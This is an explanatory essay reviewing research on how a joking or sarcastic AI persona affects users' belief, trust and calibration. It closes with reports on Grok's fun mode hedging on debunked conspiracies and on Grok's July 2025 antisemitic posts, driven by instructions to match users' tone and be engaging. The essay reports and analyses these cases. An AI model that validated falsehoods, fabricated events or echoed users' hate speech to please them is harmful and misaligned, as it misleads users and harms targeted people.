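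These effects are moderate. The pasta pun weakened people's belief that the candidate was bad at Italian food, but the average stayed above the midpoint of 4. Studies 3 and 4 also included a version that stopped after the admission, and participants believed the admission more in that version than when a pun followed it. The researchers measured participants' mood at the start of Study 4 and found that it made no detectable difference to the effect of the pun.

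Study 5 comes closest to a user asking an assistant a question because they need the answer. The candidate was applying to be either an architect or a veterinarian, and participants agreed that trouble with math would do more damage to an architect. Belief dropped by similar amounts for both, 0.64 points for the architect and 0.66 for the veterinarian. If people disregarded a joke whenever the truth mattered, the drop should have been smaller for the architect.

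That result is weaker evidence about real decisions than it looks, because the participants were paid 30 cents to imagine being a manager. A real employer has more at stake and can ask a second question. The plain and joking versions also matched less closely than in the two earlier studies. In the plain version the candidate said "I struggle with Geometry", while in the joking version geometry was where they "draw the line", which is a vaguer admission even without the pun.

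### Doubt, or a good impression?

A more serious problem is how Bitterly and Schweitzer measured belief. They asked participants how well the candidate could season food, make Italian dishes or do math, not whether the candidate's statement was true. They then reversed the scale, so that a high rating for ability counted as low belief in the stated weakness.

But the first two studies had already found that jokes make people seem more competent. A participant who liked the thyme pun might have given the same rating because the candidate seemed clever and could probably cook, without considering whether the candidate was serious. Participants might also have given that rating if they believed the candidate but took the joke as a sign that the problem was minor, since few chefs with a very poor palate would joke about it in an interview.

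Bitterly and Schweitzer argue that the joke made participants doubt the candidate's weakness, and that this doubt improved their impression of the candidate. In Study 3, the joke's effect on competence ratings practically vanished once the researchers accounted for belief in the weakness. Their model predicts this result, but it would also appear if the two ratings largely measured the same thing. The researchers never asked participants what they thought the candidate's motive was, so the model's central step remains an inference.

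These explanations lead to different predictions for a sarcastic assistant. If jokes change the inferred motive, Cynical's houseplant joke should make people less sure of the claim about bacteria. If jokes mainly make the speaker seem capable, the same joke could make people more sure of it. If joking about a weakness only makes that weakness seem smaller, the joke should not affect belief in the claim, since the bacteria aren't a weakness of the assistant's. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by asking readers how likely a neutral fact is to be true, with and without a joke beside it.

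The motive explanation still seems the most likely to carry over, at least in part, because it draws on a general account of conversation and doesn't require the statement to be about the speaker. Bitterly and Schweitzer also expect it to apply more widely, and warn that humor may harm speakers who want the audience to believe something good about them. But they tested only negative admissions, and they call for research on other kinds of claims.

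They also suggest that listeners who need the truth ask questions that leave little room for humor, such as yes-or-no ones. This is easier with a chatbot than with a job candidate. A user who wonders about the bacteria can ask, "Is that part true?", though the reply may still be wrong.

### Setting a message aside as "just a joke"

People can also believe a joking statement but give it no weight. Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne studied this in *All Joking Aside* (2007), using comedians' monologues on social issues in two experiments with 212 and 204 students. Humor was associated with less counterarguing (students thought of fewer objections to the message) but more discounting (setting the message aside as "just a joke" when forming a judgment).

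Raising few objections to a message should make people more likely to be persuaded by it, while discounting it should make them less likely. After a week, the balance had shifted and the message was more persuasive.

Discounting differs from over-doubt because it doesn't require a false belief. Suppose a user shows Cynical a business plan, and it replies that the tax office will be thrilled to learn that it doesn't exist. The user may laugh, agree that the plan leaves out taxes, and change nothing. A test of the user's beliefs would show no error, even though the assistant's most useful remark had no effect. The difference matters a good deal for advice, but hardly at all for questions about ants, which rarely lead to a decision.

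The monologues were meant to persuade, and the change was in the students' opinions. It is less clear whether belief in a plain factual claim would change in the same way. The monologues were also comic throughout, while most sentences in an assistant's answer are serious.

### The sleeper effect

Psychologists call a delayed rise in persuasion the sleeper effect. Carl Hovland and his colleagues first identified it during the Second World War, when they measured the opinions of American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film. Persuasion normally fades, but the film influenced the soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days.

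The usual explanation involves a discounting cue, which is anything that gives people a reason to reject a message, such as an unreliable source or a note saying the message is false. At first the cue keeps the message from persuading them. Later, people remember the message but no longer connect it with the cue, and it begins to persuade them. Hovland's group first thought that people forgot the cue. When tests showed that many could still name the unreliable source, they proposed that only the link between source and message had weakened. Anthony Pratkanis, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues later argued that the message and the cue both lose influence, but that the cue loses it faster when it comes after the message.

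Researchers disagreed for years about whether the sleeper effect was real. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 sets of data from 24 reports. Agreement with the message rose over time by an average of 0.08 standard deviations among people who had received a discounting cue, which is a reason to distrust the message. It rose by the same amount among people who had received no message, so on average the first group showed no extra increase. The effect was only relative, because people who had received a reason to trust the message, such as an expert source, became less persuaded over time, by about 0.2 standard deviations, while those with a reason to distrust it did not.

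The average hides large differences between experiments, and a real increase of about 0.25 standard deviations appeared under certain conditions:

- The cue came after the message. When it came first, agreement hardly changed over time.
- People were able and motivated to think about the message, because they saw it more than once, already knew a lot about the subject or had a personal stake in it.
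- The message was convincing by itself, and the cue was strong enough to cancel most of its influence at first.

In the 11 datasets that recorded whether people remembered the cue, the effect was also larger where fewer of them did. The length of the delay made no detectable difference, perhaps because people forget the message as well as the cue.

None of the 72 data sets used a joke as the discounting cue. Most used an unreliable source, and the strongest results came from disclaimers that the message was wrong. A joke may be a weaker cue than a disclaimer because it only hints that the speaker isn't serious. It may also be harder to separate from the message, because the claim and the joke can be the same sentence.

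### Headlines that begin with "Shocking!"

A more recent test used a cue closer to tone of voice. *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters* (Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments on headlines that open with words like "Shocking!" or "Warning!" In the first, which had 503 participants, some people read "Shocking! Smoking may bring lower back pain" and others read the same headline without the first word. *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025) reports that people at first believed the sensational versions less. After 54 days, with the sensational word removed for everyone, belief in those headlines had risen. A second experiment found the same pattern after two weeks. Both the early drop and the later rise were medium-sized.

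Two of the later experiments are relevant to joking assistants. In one, the researchers reminded some participants of the original headline, including the sensational word, before asking again. Belief still rose, so forgetting the cue can't fully explain the increase, and a user who scrolls back to an old answer and sees the joke again may not recover their original doubt. In the other, participants read an article and rated related statements that weren't in its headline. A sensational headline lowered belief in those statements too, and that belief also rose later. Here doubt did spread from the headline's style to related claims, as Bitterly and Schweitzer's model would predict, and the claims were not about the speaker's own weaknesses.

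The experiments don't fit well with one of Kumkale and Albarracín's conditions, because "Shocking!" comes before the message. One possible reason is that people take in a headline at a glance, so the order of its words matters less than the order of a source and a 500-word argument. Another is that seeing a headline again makes it more familiar, and people tend to believe familiar claims more. The plain headlines were also repeated, so the fair test is whether belief in the sensational ones rose more.

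All the headlines were about health, and the participants were all Chinese. The researchers used only true claims because they did not want to plant false beliefs, so people who lost their doubt in these experiments became more accurate.

### First too much doubt, then too little

Together, these findings suggest that a joke at first makes people doubt the true statements around it. The doubt seems to be gone weeks later, when people remember some of what they read but not its joking tone.

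In the second stage, belief in the true statements recovers. A reader who half-believed the true claim about bacteria in March may repeat it without hesitation in April. The danger is that the sleeper effect would also weaken the reader's justified doubts about the jokes and exaggerations.

Nabi and colleagues' finding about counterarguing makes this more likely. Readers who dismiss a claim as a joke without arguing against it have no objections to remember later, so once they forget it was a joke, they have no other reason to doubt it.

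Some jokes are riskier than others because the sleeper effect requires a message that would be convincing without the cue. Hardly anyone would be convinced that most humans can't keep a houseplant alive for three weeks. Quirky's line about ants farming while dinosaurs were still around is more likely to have this effect because it's plausible, vivid and easy to remember. A reader who took it as playful exaggeration at the time could later recall it as something they once learned about ants. The effect is also stronger in people who think hard about a message, so the least attentive readers are not always the most at risk.

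An invented example shows how the two stages could hide each other. The assistant from before makes 80 sincere statements, 90% of them true, and 20 jokes, 5% of them literally true. In the example, the joking lowers a user's confidence in each sincere statement by one point on a seven-point scale. That is a sixth of the range, or about 17 percentage points, so confidence falls from 90% to 73%. The user still recognizes the jokes and gives each a 5% chance of being literally true. A month later, the user's confidence in the sincere statements is back at 90%, but the user gives each half-remembered joke a 40% chance of being true.

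| When | Sincere statements | Jokes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after reading | 73% | 5% | 0.105 |
| A month later | 90% | 40% | 0.106 |

The overall score hardly changes, although the user has gone from doubting true statements to half-believing false ones. The percentages are made up, and ratings on a seven-point scale don't really convert into probabilities. But a researcher who tested users only once, or looked only at the total, could miss either stage.

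No participant in the studies described here went through both stages. Bitterly and Schweitzer measured belief once, right after the joke. Nabi and colleagues followed opinions for a week, and Zhou and colleagues followed beliefs for longer but used sensational words, not humor. The first stage has better support, though its measure is open to question. The second is plausible, but nobody knows how often an assistant's joke turns into a remembered fact.

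*Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (2025) reports that people's beliefs stayed more accurate when they confidently recognized which headlines had been corrected. When they were less confident, the benefit was smaller, and sometimes their beliefs became less accurate. A joking tone is much less explicit than a correction, so if people need a clear memory of a correction to keep its benefit, a vague memory that the assistant was "being funny" probably won't protect them for long.

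### One joke in an interview and a thousand in a chat

The participants in these studies met a joking stranger once. Someone who uses Cynical every day reads hundreds of its answers and might learn, for example, that it jokes at the end and is serious in the middle. The user could then doubt the last line and trust the rest, and would no longer infer anything about the assistant's general motive from a joke. On Bitterly and Schweitzer's model, a listener infers less from each new joke if they already know that the speaker wants both to inform and to amuse.

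There is evidence that people learn how often a particular speaker is ironic. *The communicative style of a speaker can affect language comprehension?*, by Stefanie Regel, Seana Coulson and Thomas Gunter (2010), describes an experiment in which participants read short passages about two speakers. At first, one speaker made 70% of the ironic remarks and the other made 30%. The next day, both were ironic equally often, but readers' brain responses about 200 milliseconds into a key word still depended on whether the remark fit that speaker's earlier behavior. Listeners also seem to use what a voice suggests about a speaker's age or social status, according to earlier work cited in *The impact of foreign accent on irony interpretation*. In the Colbert study, regular viewers were somewhat less likely to think he meant what he said.

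Users of a sarcastic assistant would probably learn most easily how often it jokes, but knowing that wouldn't tell them which lines are jokes.

To learn to tell an assistant's jokes from its serious statements, users need to find out when they were wrong. A friend who sees that you've taken a joke seriously will usually tell you. An assistant often can't see it, because a user who believes the joke has no reason to mention it. Users don't need this correction for obvious jokes, which they already recognize. Practice may therefore make them quicker and more confident with easy jokes while teaching them very little about hard ones.

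Familiarity could also affect the later rise in belief, because a user who picks Cynical from a menu gets the cue before the message. In Kumkale and Albarracín's analysis, people who got the cue first showed almost no change over time. This order would protect regular users from a delayed increase, although they might have believed the message from the start, as many people in those experiments did despite the warning. A joke at the end of a serious answer, read by someone who has forgotten which preset is on, is closer to the conditions that produced the sleeper effect.

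## Whether humor makes a speaker or a chatbot more trusted

People may trust a joking assistant more because they like it, or less because they don't take it seriously. Research on humor gives some support to both ideas, partly because researchers mean different things by trust.

Liking, credibility, persuasion and reliance are different responses to an assistant, and one often occurs without another. Suppose someone asks a sarcastic assistant whether they can eat rice that sat on the counter overnight, and it replies that they can, provided they have no plans for the weekend. Liking is enjoying the reply. Credibility is the person's belief that the assistant knows about food safety and answers honestly. Persuasion is a change of mind about the rice because of the reply, and reliance is acting on it by throwing the rice away. People can laugh at an answer and still look it up elsewhere, or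 follow advice from an assistant they can't stand.

None of these four is calibration, because a researcher can measure them all without knowing whether the assistant's claims were true. A persona that made people believe everything it said a little more would also make them believe its mistakes more. So when humor builds trust, that is an improvement only if people trusted the speaker too little to begin with.

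### Jokes by human speakers

Taken together, 369 correlations from decades of advertising research show that humor lowers the credibility of an ad's source. There is no evidence that it makes people like the advertiser more. Funny ads do attract more attention, put people in a better mood, improve their opinion of the ad and the brand, and make them more inclined to buy. The effect on opinion of the brand is only half as large as the effect on opinion of the ad.

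That trade-off is acceptable for an advertiser, since people can buy a soft drink without believing any claims about it. It is worse for an assistant, because its users mostly come to it for information.

Outside advertising, humor's effect on persuasion is also positive but small. *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) pooled 89 humor studies from various fields. The correlation between humor and persuasion was 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Roughly, if half of all people were persuaded, that would be about 56 in 100 of those who got the funny version and 44 in 100 of those who got the plain one. The correlation was 0.12 for attitudes and 0.09 for what people intended to do. It was highest for knowledge, at 0.23, so a joking assistant might at least help people learn.

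Walter and colleagues found that people with a strong interest in a subject responded better to jokes related to it. They also found that persuasion rose with the intensity of the humor up to a point and then fell. Both results favor a dry remark about the user's question over a stream of unrelated jokes.

The same analysis did not support a sleeper effect for humor. This weakens the case that people will come to believe an assistant's jokes weeks later, but doesn't rule it out, because a message meant to persuade is different from a throwaway joke.

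Political satire resembles an edgy persona more than most advertising does. *From Punchlines to Punches* (2023) pools 33 studies of political satire, with 7,469 participants, and reports no overall persuasive advantage. It covers both light-hearted (Horatian) and harsh (Juvenalian) satire.

Harsh humor can also reduce credibility. People who find satire about a subject like renewable energy too harsh may think less of its message. People also rate aggressive humor from a chatbot more negatively than friendly humor, and psychologists often class sarcasm as aggressive because it tends to entertain at someone else's expense. A bad rating for a rude joke doesn't prove that people disbelieve the facts around it, but it gives no reason to expect sarcasm to share the modest benefits of humor in general.

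### A scientist's cartoon about AI

In *Wit meets wisdom*, Frank, Cacciatore and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to humor from someone who is also a source of facts. In October 2020, they showed 2,212 Americans a screenshot of a Twitter conversation that began with an invented scientist, Dr. Jamie Devon, posting a cartoon about AI and self-driving cars. One version had no humor. The others had a machine behaving like a person, a mildly satirical joke, or both. Participants rated how funny the conversation was, how likable the scientist seemed, and whether the conversation was a legitimate source of science information.

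Frank and colleagues' main finding was that the joking versions amused people more, and that each extra point of amusement on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.48 points more likability and 0.46 points more legitimacy. They conclude that humor can make a scientist's communication seem more appropriate and legitimate.

But the same statistical model contains an effect in the other direction. Among people who were equally amused, those who had seen a joking version rated the scientist as less likable and the conversation as less legitimate. Adding the two effects gives the overall difference between each joking version and the plain one:

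| Rating and type of humor | Gain through amusement | Loss at equal amusement | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likability, humanlike machine | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.04 |
| Likability, satire | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.04 |
| Likability, both | +0.25 | −0.32 | −0.07 |
| Legitimacy, humanlike machine | +0.15 | −0.32 | −0.17 |
| Legitimacy, satire | +0.15 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Legitimacy, both | +0.24 | −0.33 | −0.09 |

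None of the jokes produced a net gain, and with about 550 people per version, the overall differences are small enough that chance could explain them. The safest reading is that the jokes made no difference on average, and that people who found them funny thought better of the scientist. This may be partly because people laugh more readily at jokes from someone they already like. Frank and colleagues tested a model in which liking came first and found no support for it, but they still warn against reading their results as proof of cause.

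Frank and colleagues deliberately left out harsh satire because they feared it would backfire. Their results therefore provide some evidence about a preset like Quirky, a little about Cynical, and none about Unhinged.

The experiment was more careful than most, because it compared several kinds of humor. Miczo and Zhao's *The Effects of Humor in the Media* reviewed 47 articles on experiments and found that most compared one funny piece of content with one that wasn't funny. Two such pieces usually differ in other ways too, since the funny one may be longer, more vivid or better written, which could change how much people believe it. Even a fair comparison can't show whether a gentler joke, or the same joke in a different place, would have had the same effect. Pooling dozens of these experiments makes the average more precise but doesn't fix this problem.

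### When the joker is a machine

In the summer of 2024, 36 people in a German laboratory and 503 people online watched a video in which someone asks a talking AI about nutritional supplements. The AI's scripted answers were mostly factual, with a few humorous and a few empathic remarks. Throughout the video, viewers rated how trustworthy they found the AI on a slider from 0 to 100.

In the laboratory, the average rating over the whole video was 66. It dropped to between 33 and 39 after each humorous remark, then quickly recovered. The empathic remarks had little effect. Ratings were highest after the AI named its sources, drew careful distinctions or explained the risks of supplements. The online viewers reacted similarly but less strongly. In interviews, some laboratory viewers called the humor fake or unprofessional, and one said it was supposed to build trust in the device but did the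 opposite.

These drops were short, and a factual answer with a source was enough to restore trust within moments. This complicates the idea, drawn from Bitterly and Schweitzer's experiments, that a joke makes people doubt everything said around it. But viewers rated the AI, not its claims about supplements, and some may have lowered their ratings just because a joke annoyed them. Everyone also watched the same video, so the ratings can't show whether an AI that never joked would have earned more trust overall. The jokes included wordplay and self-mockery, and the researchers did not test sarcasm separately.

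The averages hide large differences between viewers. The online viewers fell into four groups:

- About 7% distrusted the AI from start to finish.
- About 30% were skeptical, and their ratings fell to the mid-40s after every joke.
- About 44% were moderately trusting, and their ratings fell only to about 61.
- About 19% trusted the AI highly throughout, and the jokes made no visible dent.

The most trusting group was also the youngest, had used such AI the most and found this one the funniest. Such people are probably the most likely to choose a joking preset. If so, the AI's loss of credibility with the average viewer is weak evidence of how Cynical's actual users will react, and they may go on trusting it just as much.

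### Disagreeable chatbots

No experiment described here tested how sarcasm affects a chatbot's credibility, but one made chatbots disagreeable, which is close. Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (*Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, 2026) showed 190 people screenshots of a chatbot answering questions about sights in Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of the film *Song of the Sea*. GPT-4 rewrote each answer to express a high or low level of one personality trait while keeping the facts. The disagreeable version called the film "a lesson in why it's not a waste to care about old myths".

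Participants rated the information from 1 to 7 for qualities such as accuracy and believability. The agreeable answers averaged 4.83 and the disagreeable ones 3.81, a large difference for answers that were supposed to contain the same facts. The main comparison was between these two extremes, so some of the gap could be a bonus for being agreeable rather than a penalty for being disagreeable.

Conscientiousness, or being careful and organized, mattered even more. Careful answers scored 5.57, compared with 3.85 for careless ones. When Byeon and colleagues considered together all five traits that participants saw in a chatbot, conscientiousness predicted credibility three to four times as strongly as agreeableness. A sarcastic assistant that gives exact measurements and useful warnings might therefore lose little credibility.

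The careless answers did leave out information. The careless recipe's instruction for garlic was to "chop up a few cloves", while the careful one gave exact amounts and cooking times. The careful answers were also longer, averaging 208 words against 141. Readers who gave the careless version low scores were reacting to missing information as well as tone, and to that extent they judged it well.

Anxious answers were also rated less credible, scoring 4.58 against 5.20 for calm ones. The anxious chatbots expressed worry about each step of the recipe and added questions such as "right?" Byeon and colleagues advise designers to avoid language that suggests uncertainty to maintain credibility. This is bad advice for calibration whenever the uncertainty is real. An answer that expresses doubt about a weak claim should lose some credibility, and a persona that replaced the doubt with a confident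 joke would score better only because it hid the doubt.

The effect of sarcasm on an assistant's credibility is hard to predict from the traits that make it up. A mocking tone probably lowers credibility because it is disagreeable, but a mocking assistant also tends to sound sure of itself, which probably offsets some of the loss.

### Believing an assistant and following it

A persona that makes an assistant less credible doesn't necessarily make people less likely to follow its suggestions. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people each chat for three minutes with one of eight GPT-4o chatbots that asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. Half the chatbots were pessimistic, told never to mention hope and to focus on loss and death. Gloom is part of a cynical manner, but the researchers did not test sarcasm.

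People rated the pessimistic chatbots 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 points lower on competence, and they felt worse after talking to them. But when they then decided how much of an imaginary €10 to give, those who had talked to a pessimistic chatbot gave slightly more. The difference was at the edge of statistical significance, and pessimism accounted for only about 1% of the variation in donations.

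This is odd, because people who trusted their chatbot more, or thought it more competent, generally gave more. Each extra point of trust went with about €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of competence with €0.92. The drop in both ratings should therefore have lowered donations by around half a euro per person for the pessimistic chatbots. Generous people may rate chatbots more kindly, in which case trust would go along with giving without causing it. Either way, designers can't assume that a tone that lowers trust in a chatbot will also lower the chatbot's influence.

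In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) had 57 participants go through a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health with either a scientific or a friendly persona. The scientific persona used technical terms and statistics. The friendly one used emoji, informal language and some humor, and warned that unfiltered coffee may "mess up your cholesterol levels". In each conversation, one of the three answers contained a factual error, and links led to pages with the correct information.

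Afterwards, participants answered three true-or-false questions. The researchers found no significant difference between the personas in how often people agreed with the assistant, how many questions they got right or how much they trusted it. Two-thirds of the participants never opened a link. Participants with the friendly persona opened the source pages more often by one measure, but four people who each did so more than 20 times strongly influenced the average.

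With fewer than 60 people and three questions each, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It also tested friendly humor, which is nearly the opposite of sarcasm. Still, its design is more useful for judging a persona than asking people to rate its credibility, because it measures whether people repeated the assistant's mistake.

Warmth is also nearly the opposite of sarcasm, but a larger experiment on it clearly separated persuasion from reliance. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in Britain about a fictional city that was planning flood barriers, where experts recommended setting money aside for risks. Participants said whether they approved the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts were exaggerating, and answered both questions again.

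Some participants got a neutral assistant and others a warm one, which praised their questions and used emoji. The warmth came from instructions in the prompt, not from training the model to be warm, which can make it less accurate. Half the assistants also explained things through the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Without this tailoring, the warm assistant lowered confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than the neutral one did. With tailoring, the warm assistant was about as persuasive as the untailored neutral one.

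The assistant's tone changed how confident people said they were but had no detectable effect on what they decided. With each assistant, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. A yes-or-no decision may be too coarse to show a shift of a few points, and the flood was invented, so participants had nothing to lose. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a persona by confidence ratings alone.

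The warm assistant was less persuasive than a neutral one, but participants rated even the neutral one as fairly warm, so the result doesn't show that sarcasm persuades better.

People can be swayed even by an assistant they consider unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment with helpful, mixed and unhelpful assistants. Over four rounds with feedback, the share of disagreeing participants whom the unhelpful assistant persuaded fell from 56% to 35%. Participants also found it less likable than the helpful one and rated it less reliable, at 2.5 out of 7 against 4.1. Yet in a final round it persuaded 61% of them, significantly more than chance.

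If sarcasm makes an assistant seem less credible, that alone may not protect people from its errors. Participants noticed which assistant was often wrong, but they had quick feedback, which users of real assistants seldom get.

### How much people trust models already

Whether a loss of trust is harmful depends on how much trust people start with. Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and his colleagues compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's confidence and with whether the answers were correct. Their paper, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), covers multiple-choice and short-answer questions.

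They used a measure called expected calibration error. To calculate it, a researcher groups answers by how confident someone was in them, then finds the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were correct. The error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 70% are correct, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

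The error was much larger for people who had read the model's standard explanations than for the model itself. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people thought the models were right more often than they were. Better models may have since narrowed this gap, because the same confidence is less excessive when more answers are correct.

People also had trouble telling which answers were right, a problem UC Irvine (2025) calls a "discrimination gap" alongside the calibration gap. It reports that explanations conveying uncertainty can help users tell fact from fiction, which is another reason to be wary of a persona that sounds equally sure of everything.

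If people start out overconfident, a sarcastic persona that makes them slightly more doubtful could improve their judgment. An invented example shows how much this could help. An assistant gives 100 sincere answers, 50 on easy subjects and 50 on hard ones. It is right 90% of the time on the easy subjects and 50% of the time on the hard ones, so 70 answers are correct.

| The user's confidence | Brier score |
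|---|---|
| 90% in every answer | 0.25 |
| 70% in every answer | 0.21 |
| 50% in every answer | 0.25 |
| 90% in easy answers, 50% in hard ones | 0.17 |

A persona that lowers confidence from 90% to 70% on every subject improves the score, but only half as much as knowing which subjects are hard. If the persona lowers confidence to 50%, the gain disappears. How much doubt is useful also depends on how accurate the assistant is. If it were right 95% of the time, even the drop from 90% to 70% would make the user's judgment worse.

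General suspicion is therefore a poor substitute for telling true claims from false ones, though it may be better than blind faith. It doesn't help someone who dismisses the whole answer as "just a joke".

### The missing experiment

No experiment appears to have varied how sarcastic an assistant was and compared users' confidence in its claims with whether the claims were true. The closest design, in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), varied sycophancy instead. Novices rated their confidence in a set of statements before and after working on problem-solving tasks with a chatbot that was either more or less sycophantic. Ratings were positive if they leaned toward the right answer and negative if they leaned toward the wrong one, so being sure of a mistake scored worse than being unsure.

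The two chatbots had significantly different effects across 576 such beliefs, mainly because the less sycophantic one changed more wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones. Researchers could study sarcasm the same way by keeping the quiz and changing the chatbot's manner.

The experiments on AI described above each lack at least one part of that design:

| Experiment | What varied | What people reported or did | Comparison with the truth |
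|---|---|---|---|
| German supplement video | Humorous, empathic and factual remarks | Rated the AI's trustworthiness | No |
| Byeon and colleagues | Personality, including disagreeableness | Rated the information's credibility | No |
| Genç and colleagues | Pessimism, authority and style of reasoning | Rated trust and divided imaginary money | No |
| Degachi and colleagues | Friendly persona with some humor, or scientific persona | Answered true-or-false questions | Yes, but without confidence |
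| Yazan and colleagues | Warmth and tailoring | Rated confidence in experts and made a decision | No, since neither side was right |
| *Invisible Saboteurs* | Sycophancy | Rated confidence in statements | Yes |

A sarcastic assistant can still be sycophantic, because mocking users is different from correcting them. It can tease someone about their handwriting while agreeing with their faulty arithmetic, or make fun of a sound plan because it is easy to mock. In the sycophancy experiment, people changed their wrong beliefs more often with the chatbot that was less inclined to agree. A sarcastic assistant would help in the same way only if it also told users when they were wrong, and users could tell that the correction was serious.

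## Whether a sarcastic or edgy tone makes a model's answers less accurate

A sarcastic assistant could get more facts wrong than a plain one, or fewer. It might make more errors because a language model continues a text the way similar texts usually continue, and mocking, provocative writing is full of exaggeration and half-truths. A model instructed to imitate that tone may therefore exaggerate too.

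The argument that an edgy tone reduces errors is that it counters sycophancy. An assistant trained to please tends to go along with a user's mistaken belief, while a rude one doesn't need to keep the conversation agreeable and can say the belief is wrong. This argument and the argument for more errors could both hold for the same assistant, which would then correct users more often but also make more mistakes itself.

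Arguments that a sarcastic or edgy tone causes more errors are based mostly on Grok, while arguments that it causes fewer are based on experiments with agreeable and warm models. Hardly any of this evidence tests sarcasm separately from other traits, so its relevance depends on which trait each test changed.

### Four ways to correct the same mistake

Suppose a user writes, "Goldfish only remember things for three seconds, right?" In fact they can remember things for months. The replies below are invented.

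| Manner | Reply | Does it state the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | "No. Goldfish can remember things for months." | Yes |
| Disagreeable | "No, and two minutes of reading would have told you so. They remember for months." | Yes |
| Humorous | "No, they remember for months, so yours knows who skipped its breakfast on Tuesday." | Yes, with a joke attached |
| Sarcastic | "Right, and every lap of the bowl is a thrilling new adventure." | No, the reader has to infer it |

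A cynical preset mixes sarcasm with coldness, disagreeableness and humor, but a test of one of these traits is little evidence about the others. Coldness is only the absence of warmth, disagreeableness is a readiness to contradict people without sparing their feelings, and humor is an attempt to amuse them. An "edgy" tone adds a willingness to offend, and in Grok's case the instructions for that tone also affected which claims the model made.

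The sarcastic reply is the only one with no true statement about goldfish, which makes sarcasm hard to grade. A grader who goes by the literal words would mark it wrong, and a program that searches for words of agreement might count "Right" as sycophancy. A poorly designed benchmark could therefore overcount a sarcastic model's errors by including replies in which readers would see no error.

### Grok's fun mode and regular mode

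xAI released Grok to paying users of X in December 2023 with a regular mode and an edgier fun mode, which was the default. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, soon tried both.

Its reporters asked both modes whether injured Gazans in war videos were "crisis actors". Fun mode answered that there was some evidence on each side and left the decision to the user, while regular mode correctly answered that no evidence supported the theory. The reporters also asked about Pizzagate, a false story about a child trafficking ring in the basement of a Washington pizza restaurant. Fun mode answered that "the truth is probably somewhere in the middle", while regular mode answered that several organizations had debunked the story.

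Fun mode made these errors by giving noncommittal answers, not by exaggerating. A persona that plays with forbidden ideas can avoid calling any of them false. A user who discounted its overwrought prose would still have come away thinking that Pizzagate was an open question.

Both modes gave inaccurate answers about the war itself. Fun mode described a ceasefire after "11 days of intense fighting", which matches the Gaza conflict of May 2021, and called the damage "as visible as a supernova in the night sky". Regular mode, which got a slightly different question, gave a sober timeline that included a ceasefire and an American peace plan that never happened. The model invented events even in a plain tone, which gave readers less reason to doubt them. The comparison covers only a handful of questions to a model that is now three years old, so it is mostly of historical interest.

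### Sixteen hours in July 2025

Over the weekend of July 4, 2025, xAI changed the system prompt for Grok's account on X, which replies to users who tag it. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, and another to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

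On July 8, Grok posted a stream of antisemitic messages. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes how they began. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok replied that people with such surnames keep turning up in extreme activism and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. When another asked why, it called the Holocaust's methods effective. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a video game character.

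The posts also contained ordinary factual errors. Grok wrote that a woman in a screenshot was the owner of the Steinberg account and that she was celebrating the flood deaths. The American broadcaster NPR found what appears to be the video in the screenshot on TikTok, dated 2021, four years before the flood. The woman seems to have had no connection to the account.

xAI took Grok's replies offline that day, and at the end of the week it apologized and explained what had happened. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the explanation at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a software update had added a set of outdated instructions to the ones Grok was already following. The update stayed live for 16 hours. To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system to see whether a behavior disappears. It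 blamed three instructions:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response".
- Grok should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", and avoid repeating what the post already contained.

xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. It singled out the instruction to match a post's tone, which made Grok follow earlier posts when it should have refused.

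Only one of the three instructions xAI blamed was about being edgy; the other two told Grok to match its audience and hold its attention. If xAI is right, Grok was pleasing extremists by writing like them. Musk gave the same explanation on July 9, calling Grok "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". The best-known failure of a provocative chatbot was therefore partly a case of sycophancy, which its provocative tone did not prevent.

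There are reasons to be careful with this account. xAI gave no figures, so nobody outside the company can tell whether one line was enough to cause the behavior or whether it took all three. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025) that the "tell it like it is" line does not appear in the prompts xAI had published until then. Other instructions in the outdated set may also have contributed. The Blaze's *Grok issues a formal apology* lists instructions to be "maximally based" (slang for voicing unpopular opinions without apology) and to be humorous when appropriate. xAI also had an interest in blaming old code rather than the "politically incorrect" line it had just added on purpose.

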